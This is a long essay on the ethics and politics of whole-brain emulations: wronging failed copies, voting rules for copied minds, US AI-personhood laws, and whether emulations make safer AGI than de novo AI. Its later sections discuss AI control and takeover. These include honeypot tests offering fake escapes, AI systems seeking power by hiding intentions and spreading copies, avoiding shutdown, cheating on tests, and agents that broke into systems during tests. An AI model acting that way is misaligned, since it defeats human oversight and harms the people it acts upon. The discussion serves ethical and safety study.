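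## How emulations could be wronged

The first human emulations will probably not work properly. Their builders will guess many of the parameter values that a scan can't supply, then correct them by trial and error. A wrong guess might leave an emulation terrified or in constant pain, and unable to form a sentence. The builders would see a failed program, and would probably adjust the parameters and start again without knowing that anyone had suffered.

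### Failed versions

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveyed the moral problems that researchers would meet on the way from virtual animals to virtual people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he explained that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. He thinks that if doctors may not switch off a human in some condition, nobody may switch off an emulation in the same condition. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes his worry that this could leave us with many such "patients", who would use a lot of resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

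Unlike a hospital treating a patient, a laboratory could save a distressed emulation and pause it. This would end the distress at once and might allow the emulation to be repaired later. Pausing seems better than deleting the emulation or leaving it to run in pain, but it would also let the laboratory put off its duty forever. A project that had stored ten thousand failed versions before building one that worked would have little reason to reopen the failed ones.

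Someone would also have to notice the distress. Researchers could watch for patterns of brain activity that accompany pain in people, and stop the program if those patterns appeared. But Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation in training might spend much of its time in states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscience would be a poor guide. They add that a company has a commercial reason to prevent the appearance of suffering, which it could do without preventing the suffering itself.

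### A rule for virtual animals

Researchers will presumably emulate animals before people, and Sandberg proposed a "principle of analogy" for how to treat emulated animals. Under this principle, experimenters should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. An experiment that is too painful to do on a living mouse may also be too painful to do on an emulated one, according to a summary of his talk in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015).

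He expects people to keep disagreeing about whether software can suffer, with no easy way to prove it, so he told Live Science that it is better to be safe than sorry. Giving virtual painkillers to an emulated mouse that feels nothing wastes a little effort, but withholding them from one that feels pain hurts the mouse, and may hurt another each time the emulation is copied.

Sandberg also suggests leaving pain systems out of the simulation. Neither measure suits every experiment. Researchers testing whether a drug causes pain need a virtual animal that can feel pain, or at least react as if it can. Removing pain would also make a virtual mouse behave less like a real one.

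Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, thinks that reasoning that ends in enforceable rights for software must contain a mistake, and that we should therefore question our understanding of animal rights. But the principle only extends to the emulation whatever duties people already have to the animal, so someone who recognises no duties to mice could accept it and have none to emulated mice. In *Ethics of brain emulation*, a forum thread about a draft of Sandberg's paper, a commenter found it hard to take seriously a discussion of suffering software that never defined suffering. A definition would help, but an experimenter can manage without one by comparing the emulation with an animal she already knows how to treat.

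Sandberg hopes that human emulations will eventually provide better evidence, because researchers could ask them whether they are in pain. But their answers, like the rest of their behaviour, would be weak evidence, so the uncertainty behind his principle may last a long time.

### Flies now and mice later

The virtual flies of September 2026 are a difficult case for the principle because they have so little in common with real flies. The programmer of one version of Doom simulated punishing the fly. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical arguments mainly support the weaker claim that nobody has uploaded a fly, but even that means virtual flies can only be compared loosely with living ones. Nobody knows how much living flies feel, and few people hesitate to kill them.

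These programmers therefore have to do very little to follow the principle. Simulating an injury purely to entertain people is a bad habit and easy to give up, but there is no good reason to think anyone has tortured a fly. If a model learned as its original did and passed strict tests of faithfulness, however, its owners should treat it at least as carefully as they would a living fly.

A faithful mouse emulation would need much more protection. An experimenter would need a purpose good enough to justify the same experiment on a living mouse. They would also need to give the emulation painkillers, unless pain was the subject, and have a rule for when to stop. Between experiments the emulation would need a virtual body, somewhere to nest and probably other mice. If a researcher left it alone in an empty virtual box for eight hours at 1,000 times normal speed, it would spend about eleven months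 of its own time there.

Extending existing law to emulated mice might not protect them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages, but admits that the outsiders would then profit from abuse.

Some researchers already write as if there were no moral limits on what they can do in a simulation. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 study in which researchers simulated brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on patients, have no limitations. This attitude is probably harmless with today's models, but laboratories may keep it as the models improve.

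### What an owner could do to a person

Chomanski uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish that only he can provide and that he is free to withhold. An emulation on someone else's computer is vulnerable to the owner in this sense because it needs processing time. Small children depend on their parents almost as completely, but they grow up, whereas an emulation with an adult's mind might stay dependent for as long as it exists.

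Copying a woman without her consent might not harm her in any way she would notice. But it would create someone who wakes up believing she has a home, a job and a husband, and then learns that another woman has them.

A paused emulation misses whatever happens during the pause, even though pausing causes it no pain and a short pause may be no worse than dreamless sleep. If all its friends run at 1,000 times human speed, it misses six weeks of their lives during a one-hour pause. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations have a right to live in real time so that they can deal with the non-digital world. An emulation whose friends were all fast would have a similar interest in keeping up with them.

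Deletion is harder to judge because the harms that usually come together in death can occur separately for an emulation. Sandberg told Live Science that death might involve suffering and always ends experience and identity irreversibly. If someone deletes an emulation and restores it from last night's backup, it loses only a day, which he calls a partial death. The longer a copy has lived since its last backup, the more deleting it resembles killing. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, asking how often a company should make them and what would stop it from eventually destroying them too.

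Resetting an emulation's memory takes away part of its life and hides how its owner has treated it. In Bradley and Saad's example, a company finds that an emulation does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a vacation, so it keeps returning her to that state and never gives her another vacation. If a user is cruel to her, she suffers as much as anyone would, but she can't complain the next day or notice that the same thing has happened a thousand times. An owner could also hide mistreatment by editing her motives so that she never wanted to complain, though she might still suffer.

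An employer who controls the processor can force an emulation to work without guards, because he can pause any emulation that refuses. Sandberg would require strict privacy protection for emulations and either ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, which is in a sense their body. He thinks encryption and tamper-resistant hardware might help. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing these rules would be as selfish and ignorant as anyone else. He would rather let emulations choose between competing companies that sell protection, or between countries that want their taxes. That would help an emulation with savings and a network connection, but one that earned only enough to rent its hardware couldn't pay for protection, and one that a laboratory had cut off from the network couldn't leave.

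High speed makes mistakes much worse. If an emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed and a technician leaves it in pain from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, it will experience more than seven years of suffering.

### How making emulations safe could wrong them

If an emulation owned sealed hardware, its creators couldn't abuse it, but they also couldn't check whether it was dangerous. Bradley and Saad think this conflict is extremely difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to avoid. A developer who creates a powerful mind has a strong duty to align it with human values, but if the mind matters morally, the usual methods of alignment are likely to wrong it.

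They later apply the argument to other kinds of AI, but start with emulations for several reasons. The most persuasive is that useful emulations are not about to arrive, so nobody has an incentive to discount their interests. People can therefore judge the treatment of emulations more fairly than that of AI systems they may soon use. An emulation would also resemble a human brain, which makes its claim to moral status harder to dismiss.

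Their example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her settings start as averages across those brains, and at first she can barely function. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustment, her mind works somewhat like a dreaming or psychotic person's. She becomes coherent after another million or so. The company then tests and corrects her for about 10 million subjective years before a limited release. It tests groups of her copies for about 10 billion more before the full release.

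The 10 million years take just under two calendar years, which would require slightly more than 5,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that Emma is in distress 1% of the time.

| | Tests before limited release | Further tests before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective years | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Equivalent in 80-year human lives | 125,000 | 125 million |
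| Years of distress, if she can feel | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Expected years of distress, at a 1% chance that she can feel | 1,000 | 1 million |

Bradley and Saad think that, on current evidence, it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put it below 1%. Someone convinced that only living things can feel would put it below 1%. But even at one chance in 10,000, the further tests would cause 10,000 expected years of distress.

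These totals depend on an unusual feature of the story. Emma doesn't copy any particular person, so the company has to build a working mind out of averages. A good copy of one woman would start with her character and skills, and might need years of adjustment rather than millions of years, in which case the total distress would be far smaller. But a faithful copy of a person can still be dangerous, so its developers would want to test it, and several of the wrongs Bradley and Saad describe would remain.

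The company confines Emma to its own computers and stops her from escaping, although she has done nothing wrong. Giving her a pleasant virtual world wouldn't justify this, since it is wrong to imprison innocent people even in comfort. Governments quarantine innocent people who may carry a dangerous disease, so a short confinement might be defensible. But the company created this danger deliberately, and at 1,000 times human speed, a one-month quarantine would feel like 83 years to her.

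The company also monitors her thoughts, usually without her knowledge, to learn how she thinks when she believes nobody is watching. Even a human prisoner under constant surveillance can keep her thoughts private.

Many of the tests depend on deceiving her. The company often makes Emma believe she has escaped, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. It also puts her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive. Her grief is real even if the person she mourns never existed. The staged situations Shulman describes for soldiers would wrong the test copies in the same way, as would similar tests meant to expose a malevolent ruler. A developer who gave up these tests to spare the copies would know less about a mind about to receive power.

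The company deletes beliefs of Emma's that it dislikes, such as the belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. It also trains her out of unwanted thoughts by repeatedly making her stressed, anxious or afraid when she has them, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. Parents shape their children's values too, but usually for the children's sake, and the children can later reject those values. Developers who copied one well-chosen person might reject the copies that failed their tests instead of editing the copies' values. They would then have to decide whether to pause, delete or support the rejected copies.

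A company might reply that if it took the time to treat emulations well, a less scrupulous rival would win the race and treat them worse. Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning helps create the race, since every company can use it. That is a good reason for companies to make an agreement, but it leaves open what a careful company should do if its rivals refuse to sign.

### Consent, compensation and contentment

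Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify what happens to Emma. She can't agree to the process that creates her, and her agreement afterwards would mean little because the company has deceived her and shaped her values. Copying a single person would avoid part of this problem, because that person could consent before the scan and the copies would remember agreeing. The person might agree to a month of tests, knowing that some would involve deception but not which ones, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do.

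Some copies might still change their minds. Unlike a volunteer who withdraws from a medical trial, a copy that withdrew would have no home to go to, and its creators might consider it too dangerous to release. A copy too damaged to speak couldn't withdraw at all. And if copies are different people from their original, the original has volunteered other people without their consent.

Sandberg described a harder case to Live Science, in which an emulation volunteers for a very painful or even lethal experiment on the understanding that a backup will replace it. He said current views on self-experimentation rule this out, but that views about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before. The copy in the experiment would still feel the pain, even though the backup wouldn't remember it.

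Paying emulations, or giving them enough pleasure to outweigh their suffering, would be better than giving them nothing. But Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle him to punch her in the nose. Bradley and Saad also doubt that companies would compensate emulations, noting that many shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well.

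Compensation also has to reach whoever suffered. A company could give its first successful emulation a fortune without helping any of the earlier versions it had deleted. If it had stored those versions instead, it could repair them and give them good lives, but each would need hardware to run on. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that we would probably owe more moral consideration to human-grade AI than to human strangers. If they are right, a developer may have to support even its failed emulations, much as parents support a disabled child.

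Another possibility is to create minds that enjoy their work. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft that wants above all to dive into the Sun and send back data, and takes intense pleasure in dying this way. They think it is ethically doubtful to create such a mind without giving it a chance to reflect on and change its values. They add that nobody could give Emma such values from the start, because those values would have to come from the training that wrongs her.

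Developers could copy someone who already loved the work, which would avoid tampering with her values. But a woman who loves contract law may love it as part of a life with free evenings, friends and a garden, and her copy might hate a subjective century of nothing but contracts. Developers could find out only by running the copy, and by then any copy that hated it would already have suffered.

Not creating emulations would avoid all these wrongs. According to Chomanski, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger favours an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, while John Basl would accept more modest safeguards. Bradley and Saad suggest a global moratorium on more advanced AI and emulations until someone has an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment, but call it "perhaps unrealistic". They also make milder proposals, including a tax that would be highest for owners whose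 systems showed many signs of moral status and were treated in ways that would be very bad if they had it.

Chomanski worries that a ban would forgo the benefits of emulation and might leave it to unscrupulous people on a black market. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a high chance of a decent life. Whoever accepts will control a device that can kill the child or alter its personality at any time. Chomanski thinks accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone acted justly, but wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether it was permissible would depend on how well institutions kept people from abusing the device. He finds little solid evidence that the review boards now overseeing research on humans and animals would protect emulations.

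A ban would also leave open what to do with illegally made emulations. If police found a thousand in a secret laboratory, switching off the computers might kill the emulations, and keeping them running would cost money that nobody had agreed to pay.

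## Votes and legal rights for minds that can be copied

If a court freed those thousand emulations, some of them might ask to vote. They would have a good case, because emulations that can be wronged need laws to protect them, and people without votes can seldom rely on others to pass such laws. But if every copy had an equal vote, one person could outvote a country by making enough copies. Emulations could then lawfully take control of a government by winning elections.

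### One citizen and 200 copies

Suppose a town has 100 citizens with one vote each. One of them, Ruth, survives a brain scan and makes 200 copies of herself, which run at human speed. The town now has 300 minds. The table compares four voting rules, using an invented waiting period and copying limit.

| Rule | Votes held by Ruth and her copies | Who has the best complaint |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each running copy | 201 of 300 (67%) | The other 99 citizens |
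| One vote shared among all copies of an original | 1 of 100 (1%) | Copies that have become different people |
| A full vote for each copy after 18 years | 1 of 100, then 201 of 300 | The copies for 18 years, then the other citizens |
| One copy allowed per citizen, with a full vote | 2 of 101 (2%), or 2 of 200 (1%) if everyone makes a copy | People who want more copies or can't afford one |

Under the first rule, Ruth's side has the two-thirds majority that many constitutions require for amendments. A simple majority would have taken only 99 copies. The copies would need to run only on polling day, which would cost about $14 each at human speed, based on the $5,000 annual hardware rent in the invented example of the contract lawyers. A candidate could match the votes of ten million people for less than $140 million. Whoever controlled the hardware could also take votes away by pausing copies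 that morning.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that if people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop the richest maker of "voting-clones" from winning elections. For example, they suggest that creators share their voting power with their copies. Roger Dearnaley makes a similar proposal in *3. Uploading*, under the heading "One Upload, One Vote". He allots one vote to each biological person who once existed. If the scan destroys the brain, the emulation inherits that person's vote. If it doesn't, the original and all the emulations share one vote, though he leaves open how they would divide it.

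Sharing one vote removes the political motive for copying, and it seems fair on the day the copies wake. Forty years later, the copies might include a nurse, a priest and a judge who haven't spoken for decades and disagree about most things. They and Ruth would make up 67% of the town but hold 1% of the votes, so the other 99 citizens could tax them as heavily as they liked. Identical twins also come from a single source, a fertilised egg, and each gets a vote. The other citizens can also have children, each of whom eventually gets a full vote.

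Sharing one vote among copies would also let a thief weaken someone's vote. Anyone who stole Ruth's scan and ran nine copies of it would cut her vote to a tenth. A court could rule that stolen copies don't reduce her share, but then those copies would have no vote, although they had done nothing wrong.

A waiting period would stop people from making voters for a single election and give other citizens time to respond, but it would only postpone the outcome of the first rule. Children have to wait to vote because they start out knowing nothing about politics, whereas Ruth's copies would know as much as she did from the first day. The law would also have to specify whether to count subjective or calendar years. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week, and through 18,000 in 18 calendar years.

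If copying were limited, every permitted copy could vote immediately. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. They think a society with such machines would restrict their use, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or making parents post a bond large enough to support the child. They argue that if we would accept such restrictions for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

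A limit of one copy per citizen could still favour the rich. If only 50 of 100 citizens can afford a copy, they and their copies could hold 100 of the 150 votes. Illegal copies are another difficulty, since giving them votes would reward their creators' offence, but denying them votes would punish the copies for it.

Limiting the number of copies and giving each permitted copy a full vote seems the fairest of these rules, because it restrains the creator before any copy exists. Making copies share one vote denies political equality to people who are already alive, though at first they would remember agreeing to it. But where a government can't enforce a limit, a shared vote is probably the better safeguard. It also suits copies that exist only for an afternoon's work, since they have little time to become different people.

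### Rights that can't be divided

Dearnaley thinks uploads should have votes because they would have ordinary human desires and would resent being second-class citizens. People who expected such treatment would refuse to upload unless they were dying, and would campaign for upload rights while still alive. He concludes that a society must either prevent uploading or give uploads rights as close to human rights as it can.

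A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that many past societies kept most people powerless, and that even today no country lets every human vote. Dearnaley answered that as technology advances, a few angry people can do more damage, so an advanced society can't safely keep a large class oppressed. The commenter suggested that someone could power down troublesome uploads or copy them less often. This objection is serious because the emulations most in need of protection run on someone else's computer and can't threaten anybody, though those that own their hardware might be able to threaten sabotage.

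Dearnaley would also divide human rights and moral worth among the copies, so that together they count as one person. But a right not to be tortured can't be split into 201 parts the way a vote can. If Ruth and her copies are all in pain, 201 minds are suffering. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy may be either a new person or another instance of the same one. Someone who takes the second view might count identical copies once, but that reasoning doesn't apply to copies that have lived different lives. Every running copy should therefore have full protection from cruelty, however a country divides the votes.

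Dearnaley doesn't expect voting rules to be enough, since uploads could still outcompete biological humans by running faster, copying themselves and merging what their copies had learned. He would forbid most of these abilities or attach conditions to them, such as a loss of mental privacy or changes that made an upload care more about others. But elections are supposed to let people remove a bad government, and they would do this poorly if the government could read voters' minds and edit their values.

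### Minds with stronger claims than ours

Counting each copy as a person also causes problems when money is shared equally. Suppose the town pays each of its 100 citizens a basic income of $20,000 from a fund of $2 million. Once Ruth's copies can claim it too, everyone gets about $6,670. If a human needs $10,000 a year and a copy needs $5,000 for hardware, the payment is enough for a copy but not for a human. If the copies spend their surplus on making more copies, the payment falls to $5,000 when there are 400 claimants.

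Dividing the money by need might not help the humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. Low living costs could make an emulation a super-beneficiary even if its feelings were exactly like ours. So could high speed, by fitting thousands of years of life into one calendar year. Engineers might give other digital minds pleasures more intense than any human's, but doing this to an emulation could change it so much that it was no longer the same person.

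They distinguish this from higher moral status, which would make the same pain count for more in one being than in another. Philosophers disagree about whether any being could have a higher moral status than a human. An emulation of a human presumably wouldn't, so its claims would come from how few resources it needed to live well and how many copies there were.

Simple utilitarianism, which judges actions by total well-being, implies that humans should give super-beneficiaries everything and let themselves die out once they are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many other moral theories don't require people to give away all they own, and forbid others from taking it. But the two think ordinary commitments to equal votes, equal welfare payments and freedom to reproduce are enough to create the conflict.

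Refusing to create such beings would avoid the problem. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would override their own. People who think we have no duty to create happy people can easily accept this, but those who think good new lives make the world better would have to give up an enormous benefit.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would think this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the economy doubled every month, 0.01% of its output would equal all of today's output after a little over 13 months.

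This works for goods that the economy can produce more of, but not for land. A share of 0.01% of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Northern Ireland. A tolerable version of the compromise would have to give humans much more land and let digital minds take their share elsewhere, for example in space.

The two admit that writing such an agreement is easier than keeping it once humans are outnumbered. They propose creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They recognise that engineering someone's preferences may be wrong, but think it is easier to defend for digital minds than for human children. Programmers have to give a new machine mind some preferences, and could perhaps build it without hidden desires that conflict with them. Neither defence applies well to emulations, because a scanned person already has preferences, and loyalty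 added by an engineer might conflict with the rest of her character. It would be better to copy people who already wanted to protect humans, although their values might change.

### Giving up power voluntarily

Humans might give emulations votes and property just because they asked, without any threat. The first emulations might include people's husbands, mothers and friends. A woman who talked to her emulated husband every evening would probably support a law against deleting him, then one that let him keep his wages, and then one that let him vote. Courts might go further and apply existing anti-discrimination laws to him. Each step could be fair, but together they could leave biological humans a permanent minority.

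A fair transfer of power can still be a loss. If a small country votes in an honest referendum to join a much larger one, nobody has wronged the voters who chose this. But they have given up governing themselves, and may need the larger country's permission to leave if they regret it. Their children, who had no vote, lose self-government too.

Minorities often accept defeat in elections because they hope to win later. Humans might have no such hope if most voters were copies of a few people and kept agreeing with one another. These voters could harm humans without disliking them, for example by deciding, as health services do with expensive medicines, that the money keeping one old person alive would do more good elsewhere.

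If emulations are conscious, an impartial observer might welcome a shift of political power from humans to emulations, because the emulations would gain the political freedom that humans lost. While it remains uncertain whether they are conscious, it would make sense to protect them from cruelty first, since this would demand little of humans, and to be slower to give them votes, which humans might never be able to take back.

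One way to share power is to have two legislative chambers, one elected by humans and the other by emulations, and require both to approve any law. If emulations outnumbered humans, each emulation's vote would count for less than a human's. That is unequal, but Shulman and Bostrom note that most people think it acceptable to protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly and disabled.

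Another option is to let emulations govern their own cities while humans govern the rest of the Earth. Emulations could then copy themselves without outvoting humans. But the weaker side would depend on the stronger side to keep the agreement, and confiscation of property is more likely when the two groups live apart. The emulated husband would also become a foreigner in the place where he lives.

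### What existing law would mean for an emulated person

Several American states have begun to rule out legal personhood for AI. Legal persons can hold rights or duties, and they already include corporations as well as humans. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and says four of those states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have enacted bans. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, disagrees about North Dakota, whose legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and passed only a general definition of "person".

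Tennessee's law would almost certainly exclude an emulation from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. An emulation might argue that it isn't artificial intelligence, because its intelligence came from a human, but it could hardly deny being a program. An earlier version of the law also defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, according to LegiList's *SB 837*, but dropping that definition makes little difference to emulations.

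Utah's wording leaves more room for argument. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and other state bodies to recognise personhood in a list of things that includes artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, animals and plants. It defines "human being" as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but doesn't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer could argue that an emulation is neither artificial intelligence nor an inanimate object, so it isn't on the list. The argument would probably fail, because the sponsor said the bill identified personhood with being human, "and that's it". Idaho's shorter ban, which Liebman quotes, also lists artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, and raises much the same question.

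The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would define AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which describes an emulation very well. The bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Missouri's *HB 1746* would do the same and bar them from being spouses.

Suppose Ruth lived in Tennessee and a destructive scan killed her. Her emulation would probably have no right under state law to her house, her savings or her vote, and might itself belong to whoever owned the computer. The law would stop her copies from outvoting the town, but wouldn't protect them from their owner. Without legally protected savings of their own, emulations would also have less reason to respect human property.

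Legislators seem to have acted for reasons unrelated to uploaded people. Opposition to rights for animals and nature drove the early bills. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the sponsors' concerns in its title. Supporters also want to stop companies from blaming their software for harm.

Some arguments against AI personhood apply poorly to emulations. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. A faithful emulation would reproduce the brain's wiring in software, though anyone who thinks the physical hardware matters could still object. Hoel and Aguirre are also concerned that frontier AI systems are too much like swarms to be persons. This concern might apply to a clan of short-lived copies, but less to a single emulation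 that had lived its own life for decades.

Denying emulations personhood wouldn't entirely keep them from power. AI Frontiers notes that these laws don't settle whether non-persons can run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. A clan could perhaps control a company's property and political spending without owning anything or voting.

AI Frontiers also warns that one company could create huge numbers of digital voters, and says that banning only AI voting would address this better than denying AIs all legal status. For emulations, a voting ban would be reasonable until a government could limit copying, provided they were protected from abuse in the meantime. But the ban would need an end date or a regular review, because emulations without a vote would otherwise have to rely on human voters to notice that the law no longer made sense. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness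 Without an Exit* (2026) found neither in any of the laws and bills it examined. It suggested that Oklahoma's bill, which passed the state House by 94 votes to 2, could have been written to expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it.

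## Emulations compared with other artificial intelligence

An emulation would begin as a copy of someone whom other people had known for years. The goals of de novo AI come from its design and training, and its developers may discover them only after it starts to act. This difference matters for safety, and laws that treat an emulation like any other software ignore it.

Many people who worry about AI have therefore hoped that emulations would arrive first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Conference enthusiasts are hardly a representative sample, and the safety advantage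 they saw is smaller than it looks.

### What each would want

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" and said that they have our values. She conceded that this has downsides, and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that emulation is safer partly because nobody knows how to specify values such as fairness or happiness for a machine, whereas a copied person already has them. That argument is weaker now because language models learn from human writing what people mean by fairness. Ensuring that a system acts fairly is harder, and copying a brain doesn't solve that problem, because many people who understand fairness still act unfairly.

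*Whole brain emulation*, an assessment by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that emulations would probably have motives similar to their originals'. It adds that those motives might not last in a strange digital environment, and that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". Emulations are therefore better than AI built from scratch when nobody can predict what the AI wants, but worse when they want revenge or glory, which an AI system may have no reason to care about.

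An emulation also has to be accurate to have this advantage. Eth plots the expected safety of AI against its similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because brain-like designs are messy and hard to align with chosen values. It rises steeply near the end, where the system is close enough to a real person to have compassion. At the bottom is neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any one person. The curve is not based on measurements, but it illustrates why a poor emulation might be more dangerous than ordinary software. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that cruder methods would produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone managed a faithful copy.

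Eth thinks minor mistakes in an emulation might be tolerable because brains cope well with small disturbances. They often do, but some brain injuries change a person's character and leave their intelligence intact. A mistake with that effect is the kind to fear if the emulation has power.

### How well people could understand and correct them

80,000 Hours suggests that emulations might be easier to interpret than other human-level AI, because people have so much experience understanding human intelligence. Most of that experience comes from watching behaviour. For example, a manager might recognise jealousy in an emulated engineer but be unable to identify what led another kind of AI to sabotage a colleague's work.

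Emulations have less of an advantage over other AI when researchers try to understand their internal workings. Researchers could record every simulated neuron in an emulation, just as they can already record every number in a language model, but they would struggle to interpret either recording. Neuroscientists know roughly which parts of the brain are involved in fear or speech, which would help, but nobody could use that knowledge to find a plan for a coup among 86 billion neurons.

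Emulations would probably be harder to repair than other AI systems. Salamon says the brain looks "a whole lot like spaghetti code", programmers' slang for a program so tangled that changing one part upsets others. Developers can retrain an AI system when they dislike something it does. This often works badly, but they designed the system to be trained, whereas nobody designed the brain for engineers to adjust. Screening candidates before scanning would avoid some repairs. Eth thinks psychology and psychiatry would make emulations much easier to screen than AI built from scratch, but neither field yet has a reliable test for malevolence.

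### How fast they could improve and how they might seek power

Eth expects emulations to improve themselves much more slowly than AI built from scratch could, because the brain's tangled structure makes it hard to upgrade and limits how far upgrades can go. AI built from scratch may have no such limits, and might be far more intelligent than any human from the day it starts running. He also doubts that the first emulation would take over the world, because billions of people already have human intelligence and none of them has done so. This is reassuring only while hardware is scarce, because with enough hardware an emulation could make a thousand copies of itself overnight, which no person can do.

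Emulation might still arrive more suddenly than de novo AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests this is because emulation copies a finished design, whereas most technologies improve step by step as engineers invent each part. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same series, compared emulation to picking the lock on a nearby store of an advanced civilisation's machines. Better lock-picking gains nothing until the door opens, and then everything inside becomes available at once. Emulations could therefore arrive abruptly but improve gradually afterwards. That would leave time to stop a bad one, unless its owner already had the computers to run a million copies.

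An ambitious emulation would presumably seek power in familiar ways, by recruiting allies, hiding its intentions and putting copies of itself in useful posts. It would also win sympathy more easily than most software, since it might have a human family.

De novo AI might seek power without any ambition. According to the reading group's notes, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being killed, since both help with almost any goal. An AI system can also do harm without wanting power even as a means. The agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 need not have wanted to rule anyone. An emulated programmer might cheat on a test too, but would probably fear being caught breaking into a stranger's computer, as most people would.

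Emulations compare worst with other AI on testing. Bradley and Saad's objections to deceiving and confining Emma could also apply to de novo AI, but they are strongest when the test subject is a faithful copy of a person. If an emulation resembles a person more closely, testers can learn more from its behaviour but have less right to run the tests.

### Using emulations to build safer AI

Salamon doesn't think a world of emulations would be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so emulation leads to AGI unless someone permanently halts the research. She argues that emulations might still make developing AGI safer.

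People could prepare for emulations before the technology exists. They already know a great deal about human psychology, so they could decide whom to scan and design institutions that reward honest behaviour. It is harder to prepare for an AI system whose design nobody has seen.

Fast emulations could also monitor the less human AI that came after them. If an AI system carried out an attack in one second, a human guard would have no time to react, but an emulated guard running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly 17 minutes. Eth adds that emulations could help train AI systems in human values, because they could give feedback on a system's behaviour much faster than people can.

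Salamon also expects emulations' speed to change how they do research. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so computers would never seem to them to improve. A 90-day training run would last almost 250 subjective years for a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed. Methods that rely on enormous computations would become less attractive than careful theory. She cites a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. She thinks this "law" would stop applying to emulations.

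Her boldest claim is that a country that won an arms race to build emulations could use its lead to design safety measures. The United States built an atomic bomb four years before any other country. If a country had a similar lead with emulations and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years for this work.

Only the thinking would get faster. Suppose a safety project would take human researchers four years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish and hardware to arrive. An emulated team would do the thinking in less than 18 hours but still wait two years. In a four-year lead, it could complete two such projects one after the other, while humans could complete one. More computers would let the team run more experiments side by side, but it would also need computers for its own thinking. The lead may be fairly described as 4,000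 years if making AI safe is mostly a mathematical problem, but if it takes trial and error on large systems, the lead is worth little more to an emulated team than it would be to humans.

The researchers' values might also drift over 4,000 subjective years. The team could restart from saved states every twenty subjective years to prevent this, but that would take 200 generations, and the later ones might spend most of their time reading their predecessors' notes.

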